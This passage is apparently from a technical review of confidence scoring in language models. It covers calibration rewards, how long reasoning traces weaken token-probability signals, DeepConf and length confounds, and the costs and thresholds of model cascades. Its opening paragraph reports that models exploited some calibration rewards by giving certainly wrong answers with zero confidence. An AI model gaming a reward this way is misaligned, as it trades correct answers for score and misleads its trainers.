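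*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a badly designed reward can score an answer that is certain to be wrong above the model's best answer. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that states 70% confidence in an answer with a 70% chance of being right averages −0.21. If it instead gives a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it loses nothing. The paper shows that a reward combining correctness with the Brier penalty avoids this problem as long as the Brier term has a weight of at most 1. Combining correctness with a logarithmic penalty does not avoid it, and the paper reports models exploiting such rewards on real datasets.

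Scoring a model's confidence during training can also lower its accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Confidence and correctness tend to go together, so a training step that makes correct responses more likely also raises confidence, and one that lowers confidence makes correct responses less likely. They compared several methods on Qwen3-8B, including CCGSPG, which changes the GRPO objective according to the model's token probabilities. The table averages their results over the five maths benchmarks.

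| Training | Confidence score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.776 |
| GRPO | token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.749 |
| CCGSPG | token probabilities | 57.6% | 0.231 | 0.815 |
| GRPO | stated by the model | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |
| RLCR | stated by the model | 56.5% | 0.137 | 0.754 |

RLCR's accuracy is almost 4 points below the best GRPO result, but 3 of those points seem to come from asking the model to state its confidence, since the GRPO model also lost them when it had to state one. The calibration reward itself lowered accuracy by about 1 point on average, though by 7 points on the 2024 AIME. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and with a plain correctness reward, and found that RLCR did not consistently lower accuracy. RLCR was more accurate on medical diagnosis (55% against 50%) and slightly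 less accurate on questions with missing information (17% against 19%) and on short programs (27% against 29%).

Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, is designed to avoid the conflict by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The confidence target combines whether the response was correct with the share of correct responses in the sampled group. DCPO's accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as ordinary GRPO's, and its ECE was 0.128. On the two AIME sets and MATH-500, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.95, compared with 0.73 to 0.74 for token probabilities after GRPO.

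DCPO and RLCR improve a model's stated confidence, not its token probabilities. In the table, only CCGSPG improves the token-probability score, raising AUROC by 0.07 but lowering accuracy by nearly 3 points. All three methods need questions with checkable answers and access to the model's weights, so they are most useful to the companies that train models. Someone who downloads a finished model has to use its scores as they are or recalibrate them with labelled answers.

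## Does the signal survive long written reasoning?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A confidence score can use either the trace or the few tokens of the final answer. The trace usually determines the final answer, so the model gives the answer's tokens probabilities near 1 whether or not the answer is right. The trace contains more signs of uncertainty, but most of its tokens are predictable connecting text, so averaging over all of them hides the uncertain ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, because OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off.

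### Answers that follow from the reasoning

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied this effect in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In one example, the model answers "3 inches" both with and without written reasoning, when the right answer is 2. It gives the wrong answer a higher probability after reasoning, because the reasoning has already converged on that answer.

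The table compares an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version trained to reason. It shows the prediction-rejection ratio for each (0 for a random ranking, 1 for a perfect one) when the score is the probability of the final answer.

| Questions | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
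| OK-VQA (pictures plus general knowledge) | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| MathVista (maths with pictures) | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |

On MathVista, the model trained to reason was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 63.6% for direct answers, but its answer probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. For three other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answer probabilities also distinguished right from wrong less well when the models were prompted to reason.

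Squeezing every score towards 1 would not have changed the ranking, so the remaining differences between scores must reflect something other than correctness. One possibility is how strongly the trace points to its conclusion. Welch and colleagues found that an answer's probability tended to be higher when the trace mentioned it more often, even among wrong answers. On MathVista, they also found that the probability of the eventual answer rose at almost the same rate as the trace progressed, whether that answer was right or wrong.

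To test the explanation, they masked every mention of the answer in the trace and remeasured the probability of the same final answer. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions, this raised the prediction-rejection ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, however, masking the answer raised the ratio only from 0.115 to 0.200, far below the 0.522 for direct answers. The calculation left in the trace can still determine the result, so masking the result presumably leaves the model almost as certain. Masking is therefore a good way to test the explanation, but it does not reliably restore the signal.

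A more extreme experiment used 200 MathVista questions. The model reasoned and answered, then repeated this several times with all its earlier text still in the conversation. The log-probability of its answer was clearly below zero at first, but after one repeat it was close to zero, which means near certainty. Welch and colleagues attribute this to the model repeating itself, not to greater accuracy. A system that asks a model to reconsider should therefore not treat the token probabilities of the second answer as new evidence.

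Text-only models can have the same problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3, which can answer with or without long reasoning using the same weights. In the 8-billion-parameter version, correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones when reasoning was off, but lower log-probabilities when it was on. A later section describes an arithmetic test in which the signal also fell below chance.

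### When the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured when three open models of 14 to 26 billion parameters settled on their answers to maths, logic and science questions. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, added the marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the probability of the most likely next token.

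When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, worked on competition maths, its confidence at most points was close either to its level before any reasoning or to its level at the end. The largest rise in confidence between consecutive sentences was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After this jump the answer rarely changed, though the model often went on checking its work. The jump came, on average, after 43% to 68% of the reasoning tokens for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, and after 13% to 23% for gemma-4-26B.

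Altering numbers in the trace before the jump changed the model's answer much more often than altering numbers after it. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in the text up to the jump and discarded the rest, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95%.

The sample probably exaggerates how sharp the change is. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where the model had been wrong without reasoning and where reasoning had raised its confidence by at least 0.5. This selection guaranteed a large rise, but not that it would happen in one sentence. Hwang, Heo and colleagues also saw sudden jumps when models arrived at correct answers (*Oops, Wait*, 2026).

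If confidence has only two common levels, and the final answer comes long after the switch to the higher one, the answer's probability can give little information about how doubtful the question was. The earlier part of the trace varies more. In some traces, the model gave one or more temporary answers, with an average probability of 0.69, and later abandoned them. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer, so a long trace can also be a sign of difficulty.

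### Why a plain average hides the doubt

In an earlier section, one doubtful date lowered the mean log-probability of a 20-token answer by 0.08. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, the same date would lower it by about 0.00016. A small difference in how much routine text two traces contain could easily outweigh that effect.

*U-Space* (2026) kept the question and answer fixed and padded the reasoning by counting "1, 2, 3" and so on, which should not change how certain the model is. The summed and averaged scores moved in opposite directions, while a score based on the first token of the answer barely moved. Presumably each extra number added a little uncertainty to the sum, but the numbers were so predictable that they lowered the average uncertainty per token.

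Some words in a reasoning trace have different probabilities depending on whether the final answer is right. Hwang and colleagues measured the probability of each paragraph's first word in traces from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. "Wait" had an average probability of 25.8% when the answer was wrong and 15.4% when it was right. "Therefore" averaged 1.6% when the answer was wrong and 4.1% when it was right. These differences are large, but the words make up a tiny part of the text.

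In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) aligned 3,200 reasoning traces at the point where the answer first appears and averaged them. Token confidence also changed sharply at that point in the average. The change was not readily visible in a single trace, which is all a cascade has when it scores a cheap model's answer.

### DeepConf

The best-known repair is DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*. It scores stretches of a trace separately, so that a bad patch can't disappear into the overall average. It starts from a confidence for each token position, based on the k most likely tokens:

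token confidence = −(log p₍₁₎ + log p₍₂₎ + … + log p₍ₖ₎) / k

As with self-certainty, a higher value means more confidence. If k covered the whole vocabulary of V tokens, the two measures would differ only by a constant, log V. Using only the top few tokens, usually 20, takes much less storage.

DeepConf then averages token confidence over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens. A trace's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10% of its window averages, or the average confidence over its last 2,048 tokens or last 10% of tokens.

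Fu and colleagues used these scores to choose among many attempts at the same question. They weighted each trace's vote by its confidence, whereas a majority vote counts every trace equally and picks the most common answer. They could also keep only the most confident 10% of traces before the vote. They tested five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on four maths competitions and, for three of the models, on graduate-level science questions. With 512 traces per question, majority voting averaged 83.0% accuracy across the 23 combinations of model and dataset.

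| Score for each trace | Weighted vote, all traces | Weighted vote, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| Lowest window | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Lowest 10% of windows | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Last 10% of tokens | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| First 10% of tokens | 83.0% | 81.9% |

Weighting alone gained almost nothing. Filtering gained up to 1.6 points over a majority vote, but filtering by a plain average already gained 0.9 points. The best tail score gained 0.7 points more than the plain average, and the lowest window gained 0.5 points more than the plain average.

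Even the lowest window's half-point lead over the plain average comes from one combination. On the 2025 HMMT maths competition, filtering GPT-OSS-120B's traces by their plain average cut accuracy from 92.9% to 80.3%, while filtering by the lowest window cut it only to 92.0%. Over the other 22 combinations, the two scores tie at 84.1%, and the last 10% of tokens still leads both by about 0.4 points. The HMMT set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

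The paper's headline result is 99.9% accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, compared with 97.0% for a majority vote. The largest gain was on HMMT with a smaller model, DeepSeek-8B, where the tail score raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9%, though the plain average did just as well, at 84.3%. In other cases the most confident traces shared a wrong answer. For example, filtering by the tail score lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 82.6% to 75.7%. Keeping the top 90% of traces was safer but raised accuracy by only a few tenths of a point.

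DeepConf can also save tokens. Its online version finishes 16 traces for each question and uses them to set a confidence threshold. It then stops any later trace when the confidence of a window falls below that threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. For three models on four competitions, the stricter version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 traces, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points. Part of the saving comes from stopping when the votes agree. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, stopping low-confidence traces cut the tokens by 30%, and also stopping when the votes agreed raised the saving to 67%.

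Althoubi's tests agree that weighting votes by confidence does little. With eight traces per question, none of 280 combinations of model, benchmark and weighting method beat a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted voting gave the same answer as majority voting in 98.5% of cases, and was right in 56.3% of the rest. Eight traces are too few for keeping the top 10%, however, so this doesn't test the setting in which DeepConf did best. (A later section compares DeepConf with trained verifiers.)

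### Testing the score against length

Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones, so a windowed score might predict correctness only because it falls as a trace grows. Mallappa (2026) tested this in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote 16 traces of up to 8,192 tokens for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 grade-school problems from GSM8K, for a total of 8,000 traces.

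The main measure was AUROC within each problem, which keeps differences in difficulty between problems from affecting the result. It requires problems with both right and wrong answers, of which there were 31 in MATH500 and 96 in GSM8K. Traces that hit the token limit before giving an answer were excluded because they would have made length look more informative than it was.

Like Vashurin and colleagues, Mallappa removed the effect of length with a fitted line, but first subtracted each problem's averages and used the logarithm of trace length. If the AUROC is still above 0.5 after this correction, the score provides information that length does not.

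| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone, shortest trace ranked first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |
| Rapid fluctuations in confidence, length removed | 0.554 | 0.549 |
| Trained mix of fluctuation speeds, length removed | 0.509 | 0.601 |

Counting tokens did better than DeepConf's score on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. With length removed, the lowest window was no better than guessing. The 95% intervals were 0.372 to 0.607 on MATH500 and 0.463 to 0.575 on GSM8K, so any remaining signal on GSM8K is weak, while the MATH500 result is less certain. The plain average of token confidence also dropped to about chance. Shorter windows helped on MATH500 but not on GSM8K. On MATH500, a moving average that mostly covered the last few hundred tokens reached 0.684. No filter beat length on either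 set.

The lowest window has the same kind of length bias as the lowest token probability, because both are minimums. The bias matters here because the confidence of these traces drifted slowly, over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a moving average preserves such drifts. If confidence varied independently from token to token, the bias would hardly matter, because averaging 2,048 values would shrink their standard deviation about 45 times.

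Mallappa checked this explanation within single traces, where the question and final outcome are fixed. As the scored part of a MATH500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74 on average. Shuffling the tokens, which keeps the same confidence values but destroys the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. In artificial signals with the same pattern of drift but random timing, it was 1.10. Drift alone can therefore explain the whole effect, without any loss of confidence near the end.

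Some information remained after controlling for length. Wrong traces had slightly more rapid fluctuation from one token to the next, and on GSM8K a trained combination of fluctuation speeds still had an AUROC of 0.601. Wrong traces also contained more words such as "Wait", with 6.7 per thousand tokens on MATH500 compared with 5.8 in right traces. Confidence dropped sharply at these words and recovered within about 50 tokens, in much the same way in right and wrong traces. These signals were all too weak to be useful, and adding the fluctuation score to length didn't improve on length alone.

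Early stopping did no better. In a simulation on MATH500 with half the usual tokens, the best confidence-based rule was 88.4% accurate, compared with 90.0% for simply sampling fewer traces. On GSM8K, all these methods were within 0.6 points of one another.

Mallappa acknowledges the study's limits. It tested one small model on two fairly easy sets of problems. Of the traces that reached an answer, 44% on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than one window, so their lowest-window confidence was just the average over the whole trace. DeepConf's reported gains came from larger models on harder problems with longer traces. Lowest-window confidence should still fall with length there if confidence drifts the same way, but the link between length and correctness may differ.

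### A score learned from the whole curve

The windowed scores assume that the useful information is in the stretch with the lowest confidence or at the end. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, instead trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace's final answer is right from its last 2,048 token-confidence values. The network doesn't receive the question, the trace's text or the answer.

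The NeuralConf experiments used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Mallappa, with 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks and 128 traces per question. Each benchmark's questions were split into 600 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for the final test. Unlike DeepConf, NeuralConf needs labelled answers for training. The table shows accuracy on the test questions when each trace's vote is weighted by its score.

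| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU (science and maths subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Tail score, top 90% of traces | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Tail score, top 10% of traces | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

NeuralConf did best on all three, but it gained only 0.3 to 0.7 points over a majority vote, or about one to two questions out of 300. It beat the tail score with the top 90% of traces by about one question. The comparison does not include a plain average or length. Keeping only the top 10% of traces did worse than a majority vote. Liu and colleagues attribute this to having 128 traces instead of DeepConf's 512, which left only about 13 votes after filtering.

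Voting is a weak test of a score because most questions have the same winner however the votes are weighted. Liu and colleagues also measured how well NeuralConf separated correct traces from incorrect ones, and it beat the tail score at every input length they tried. Its lead was sometimes smaller on ReClor, a test of logical reading with closely matched options. Both scores were only slightly better than chance on ReClor with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but improved with a 7-billion-parameter model.

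Length may explain part of NeuralConf's success too. Traces shorter than 2,048 tokens are padded at the start, so the network may be able to infer their length from where the padding ends. The paper's experiment with 64-token windows is harder to explain by length, because such short windows can't reveal it directly. Windows near the end of a trace generally separated right and wrong traces better than earlier ones, which fits the failure of the first 10% of tokens in DeepConf's results. But confidence near the end may still vary with the trace's total length, so only a test that controls for length would show whether length explains the result.

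### Do windowed scores add anything to a token count?

The best available evidence suggests that DeepConf's lowest-window score doesn't survive long written reasoning, at least for a small model choosing among attempts at the same maths problem. A tail score should in principle hold up better, because it covers a fixed number of tokens and isn't a minimum, so a longer trace doesn't automatically lower it. It also did slightly better than the lowest window in DeepConf's own results. But none of the confidence scores Mallappa tested, including the tail score, did better than trace length.

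*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link across models between changes in reasoning length and changes in confidence. Its experiments suppressed or inserted particular phrases, which changed the length of the traces considerably. Traces of similar length had similar confidence regardless of how their wording was changed. This is evidence against length as a general cause of confidence, but it doesn't solve the problem with a score that takes the minimum over a growing number of windows.

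Unlike Mallappa's study, a cascade has to rank answers to different questions, where both length and confidence can reflect how hard the question is. Length can be a very good score for this. In Althoubi's experiments, it reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark for a model with no reasoning training, though earlier work that Althoubi cites put it at 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models. Windowed confidence may add information that length doesn't provide when the questions differ, but Mallappa's design can't test this.

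Anyone planning to use a windowed score in a cascade should therefore compare it with a plain token count on the same labelled questions. A token count doesn't require access to probabilities, so there is no reason to record them if the count ranks the answers equally well.

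## How does a cascade turn a score into a decision to escalate?

A cascade compares the score, whether it is a mean log-probability or a token count, with a threshold chosen in advance. If the score reaches the threshold, the cascade keeps the cheaper model's answer. Otherwise, it returns the stronger model's answer. With more than two models, every model but the last has its own threshold, and if the cascade reaches the last model, it always keeps that model's answer (*Is Escalation Worth It?*, 2026).

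The best-known early cascade of large language models is FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced in 2023. It calls commercial models from cheapest to most expensive and stops at the first answer that passes a learned confidence threshold. Later systems mostly keep this design but choose the threshold differently.

### What a cascade costs

Let a call to the small model cost 1 and a call to the large model cost g, and let r be the fraction of questions that the cascade escalates. The small model runs on every question and the large one on a fraction r of them, so

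average cost per question = 1 + rg.

Always calling the large model costs g. The cascade is cheaper if 1 + rg < g, which means that g(1 − r) > 1, or

g > 1/(1 − r).

For example, if the large model costs 12 times as much per question as the small one (g = 12) and the cascade escalates 40% of questions (r = 0.4), the cascade costs on average 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 5.8 times as much per question as the small model, compared with 12 times for the large model alone. At that escalation rate, the cascade is cheaper than the large model alone whenever g is more than about 1.67.

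Under the same condition, a cascade must keep more than 1/g of the small model's answers to save anything. In *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026), the larger model costs 2.7 times as much as the smaller one, so the threshold is 37%. With two Llama models on MMLU, one setting kept only 31%. The cascade then cost 2.86 times as much per question as the small model alone, compared with 2.70 times for calling the larger model every time.

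Some scores require several answers from the small model. Drawing k samples raises the cost to k + rg, and the break-even condition becomes g > k/(1 − r). With g at 12 and r at 0.4, five samples raise the cost from 5.8 to 9.8. Ten samples raise it to 14.8, so the cascade costs more than the large model alone. (The true cost is somewhat lower if the question is long, because the model needs to read it only once.)

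Dou and colleagues draw 16 samples from every model their cascade consults. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested a three-model version of this cascade on 300 MMLU questions in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026). The cascade cost 34.6 times as much as one call to the smallest model and was right 85.0% of the time. A single call to the largest model cost 4.8 times as much as one to the smallest and was right 88.3% of the time.

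Both g and r are easy to misjudge. The value of g should be the ratio of the two models' costs per question, not of their prices per token. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), Burleigh tested cascades that judged whether students at Khan Academy had shown they understood a maths problem. GPT-5.4 cost about 10 times as much per token as GPT-5.4 nano but 23 times as much per decision, presumably because the larger model reasoned before answering and the smaller one didn't.

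*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) points out that hard questions are often longer and so cost more. Suppose g is 12, r is 0.4, and the escalated questions each use three times as many tokens as the others. They then account for two thirds of the tokens, and the cascade's saving falls from 52% to 25%.

Burleigh's cascades used a confidence written out in the small model's output instead of token probabilities, but the same cost formula applies. With the measured values of g and r, the formula reproduces the savings Burleigh reports on 2,100 decisions.

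| Small model, then large model | g | Share escalated | Saving compared with the large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.3 | 13% | 81% |

The GPT pair has the largest difference in cost but saves the least, because it escalates nearly half of the decisions.

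With three or more models, checking each one only against the next can mislead. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with models that cost 1, 2 and 100. The first model answers only 10% of questions itself, but the pairwise rule requires half, so it seems to be a waste of money. However, the second model's score is too low on all of those questions, so without the first model they would go to the third. The average cost is 12.8 with the first model and 22 without it. The only safe test is to compare the cost of the whole cascade with and without the model in question.

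### How long the user waits

The large model can't start until the small one has finished, because the score depends on the complete answer. The average wait therefore follows the same formula as the average cost, but the small model's advantage in speed is usually smaller than its advantage in price. If the small model takes 1 second, the large one takes 3, and 40% of questions are escalated, the average wait is 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 seconds, compared with 3 for the large model alone. Users whose questions are escalated wait 4 seconds.

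Burleigh measured both the typical wait and the wait that only the slowest 5% of decisions exceeded.

| Models | Median, large alone | Median, cascade | Slowest 5%, large alone | Slowest 5%, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5.3 s | 2.1 s | 14.8 s | 8.2 s |
| GPT | 3.4 s | 1.2 s | 11.2 s | 10.5 s |
| Gemini | 9.1 s | 1.6 s | 36.2 s | 14.4 s |

The median wait can make a cascade look faster than it is, because when fewer than half of the questions are escalated, the median is the wait for a question the small model handled alone. The GPT cascade cut the median by 64%, but its slowest decisions took almost as long as before. Those slow decisions matter most for a service with a guaranteed maximum response time. Starting both models at once would remove the extra wait, but it would mean paying for the large model on every question.

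### Choosing the threshold

If the only constraint is a budget, a developer can set the threshold without labeling any answers as correct or incorrect. They can score a few hundred ordinary questions and choose the threshold so that the share of questions scoring below it matches the share they can afford to escalate.

To choose a threshold that meets an accuracy target, the developer needs labelled questions, usually a few hundred or more. The developer runs both models on all of them and records the small model's score and whether each model's answer is right. From these records, the developer can calculate the accuracy and cost the cascade would have had at any threshold, without running either model again.

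Burleigh tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 in this way and discarded any that another threshold beat on both cost and accuracy. From the rest, Burleigh picked the cheapest whose chance-corrected agreement with human markers was within 0.02 of the large model's. That threshold was 0.77 for the Claude pair. No threshold met the target for the Gemini pair, whose small model produced only three different confidence values, so changing the threshold could produce only a few different sets of escalations. Burleigh chose and tested the thresholds on the same decisions, which can inflate results, but choosing them on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest changed the agreement by less than 0.005.

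A few hundred labelled examples are enough to choose a reasonable threshold but not to estimate its error rate precisely. Suppose a threshold keeps 180 of 300 labelled answers and 9 of the 180 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7% to 9.2%. Trying many thresholds and picking the one that looks best also makes the observed error rate somewhat too optimistic.

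A designer who has calibrated probabilities and can put a price on a right answer can calculate the threshold directly, much as in Chow's rule. Suppose a right answer is worth 30 units, and the large model costs 12 units and is right 90% of the time. If the small model's answer has probability p of being right, escalation is worthwhile when 30 × (0.9 − p) > 12, or p < 0.5. Elbakoury and colleagues warn against using the difference between the two models' costs here, because the cascade has already paid for the small model. If the small model costs 1 unit, using the difference of 11 would raise the threshold to 0.53 and escalate some questions at a loss. The calculation also assumes that the large model is right as often on the escalated questions as on the rest, which may not be true.

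### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression is a common way to convert a raw score into a probability. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) applied it to 75,000 search queries from a company's photo-management system. A 4-billion-parameter model extracted up to six details from each query, such as the camera and lens, and a 12-billion-parameter model served as the backup.

UCCI first averages the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens over the whole output and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher number means more doubt. It then marks the small model's output on each of 22,500 labelled queries as wrong if any detail is wrong. Isotonic regression finds the error probabilities that best fit these right-or-wrong marks without ever letting the probability of error fall as doubt rises.

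The usual algorithm sorts the answers by doubt and starts each at 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm merges the two and assigns both the average. It repeats this until the values never fall. An invented example with eight answers shows the result.

| Doubt | Wrong? | Starting value | Final error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | no | 0 | 0 |
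| 0.05 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | yes | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.11 | no | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.15 | no | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.26 | no | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | yes | 1 | 1 |

The third answer's value is higher than the fourth's, so both are replaced by their average, 0.5. That is still higher than the fifth answer's 0, so all three are replaced by their average, 0.33. A new answer with a doubt of 0.10 then has an estimated error probability of 0.33.

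In UCCI, this step reduced the expected calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03, measured on the same queries that Kotte used to fit it. Kotte then used 15,000 other queries to find the lowest-cost threshold that reached an F1 of 0.91, and tested the cascade on the remaining 37,500. F1 combines the share of extracted details that are right with the share of true details that the model finds. The cascade's reported cost was 2.08, compared with 3.02 for the large model alone, a saving of 31%.

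This saving overstates the cascade's advantage over using the large model alone. The large model's F1 was 0.932, so the cascade lost some accuracy. The cost formula also includes only one model per query, although the small model runs first on every query. The reported costs imply that UCCI escalated about 53% of queries. Including the small model for those queries too gives 1 + 0.535 × 3.02 = 2.61, which reduces the saving to about 13%.

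At this price ratio, sending queries to the large model at random might have done as well. A random split would need to send about 74% of queries to the large model to reach an F1 of 0.91, but it would cost about 2.50 because it wouldn't run the small model on those queries. (This assumes the F1 of a mixture is the average of the two models' F1 scores, which is only approximately true.) The score helped UCCI choose which queries to escalate, but with g at only 3, the cost of running the small model first cancelled out the benefit. With g at 10 and the same escalation rate, the cascade would save 37% and the random split only about 23%.

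Calibrating scores with isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, so a threshold on the calibrated score escalates the same queries as some threshold on the raw score, apart from ties. The experiment therefore doesn't support Kotte's conclusion that calibration deserves the most engineering effort, ahead of tuning the threshold.

One of Kotte's baselines used the same raw doubt score with a different method for choosing the threshold, and cost 2.18 at the same rounded F1. If the two thresholds had given exactly the same F1, they should have escalated nearly the same queries at nearly the same cost, so the cost difference must come mainly from where the thresholds fell. Calibration is still useful when the developer wants to set a threshold from prices, as in the example with 30 units, or to change it later without another search.

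### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods use the ranks of scores on labelled examples and can guarantee an error rate on new questions, which neither a search nor isotonic regression can do. *RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a conformal method in a system with four models, from a small classifier to GPT-4 Turbo. A router picks the starting model, and the cascade escalates if the answer's uncertainty, measured as the average of 1 minus each token's probability, is too high.

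RouteNLP sets each threshold using 500 labelled examples per task and model. It discards the examples that the model handled badly and sorts the remaining n from least to most uncertain. The threshold is the uncertainty of the example at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. If 400 examples remain, this is the 381st.

The formula limits how many good answers the cascade escalates needlessly. If a new good answer comes from the same source as the 400, it is equally likely to take any of the 401 possible places in the ranking, so it has a 381/401, or 95%, chance of falling at or below the threshold. The formula doesn't limit how many bad answers the cascade accepts, because the calculation never uses their scores. It therefore doesn't support the guarantee Guo and colleagues state, that the probability of an answer being both bad and accepted is at most 5%.

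Suppose the other 100 of the 500 answers are bad and the uncertainty score is useless, so good and bad answers have the same distribution of scores. The threshold then accepts about 95 of the bad answers, which is 19% of all questions and nearly four times the promised limit.

RouteNLP accepted bad answers on 4.2% of benchmark questions and 4.8% of queries in an eight-week customer service trial that handled about 5,000 a day. Both rates are within the 5% target, but they depend on how often the models were right and how well the score detected their mistakes. The cascade still seems to have been useful, since removing it lowered quality from 97.1% to 95.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's and reduced cost only from 15.9% to 13.4%.

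Sun and colleagues use a formula that does limit accepted errors. They fix the thresholds first, run the cascade on n new labelled questions, and count the m wrong answers that it accepts. The cascade passes if

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the largest acceptable share of all questions that get a wrong answer the cascade has accepted. The added 1s stand for a future question, on the pessimistic assumption that the cascade accepts a wrong answer to it. With n at 500 and α at 0.05, the cascade may accept at most 24 wrong answers. The useless score above would accept 95 and fail.

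For a cascade of several models, Sun and colleagues divide α among the models and test each separately. If any model fails its test, the system switches to a backup policy chosen in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers from that policy, or wrong answers the cascade returns when no model's score reaches its threshold.

They tested three open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most plausible continuation), the score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On grade-school maths, it was based on the final answer's tokens. The smallest limits that the cascade passed were 0.30 on maths, 0.35 on MMLU and 0.40 on HellaSwag, which are far too loose for most uses. At the limit of 0.45 used for the main comparison, the cascade's guarantee was valid, but the middle model alone was cheaper to run and more accurate on all three tests.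 On maths, the middle model was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the cascade.

Conformal Cascade avoids RouteNLP's mistake differently. It calibrates on the score of the *correct* answer to every labelled question, including those the model got wrong. For a new question, it lists every answer that scores well enough and keeps the model's answer only if the list contains exactly one. Dou and colleagues score each answer by the share of samples that gave it, but note that a token probability would also work.

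Suppose that during calibration the correct letter has a probability of at least 0.15 on 95% of multiple-choice questions. If a model then gives A 0.70 and B 0.20, both letters reach 0.15, so the cascade escalates. If it gives A 0.80 and B 0.10, only A reaches 0.15, so the cascade accepts A. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 5% for each model in the cascade, so at most 10% for two models. Dou and colleagues recommend at least 200 labelled examples per model.

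All these guarantees assume that the new questions and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. If customers start asking about a new product, a new answer is no longer equally likely to take any place in the old ranking, so the 95% is no longer guaranteed. The model may also be wrong more often at the same level of uncertainty. When Guo and colleagues changed the subject matter of the questions, the share of bad answers that RouteNLP accepted rose from 4.2% to 8.1%. They recalibrated weekly during the trial and advise treating a conformal threshold as a starting point that needs monitoring.

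### Deciding token by token

A cascade can also decide whether to escalate at each token instead of waiting for the whole answer. In the simplest version, the small model writes a token if its top probability is high enough, and otherwise the large model writes it. This wastes little of the small model's work, but it can be slow because each call to the large model produces only one token.

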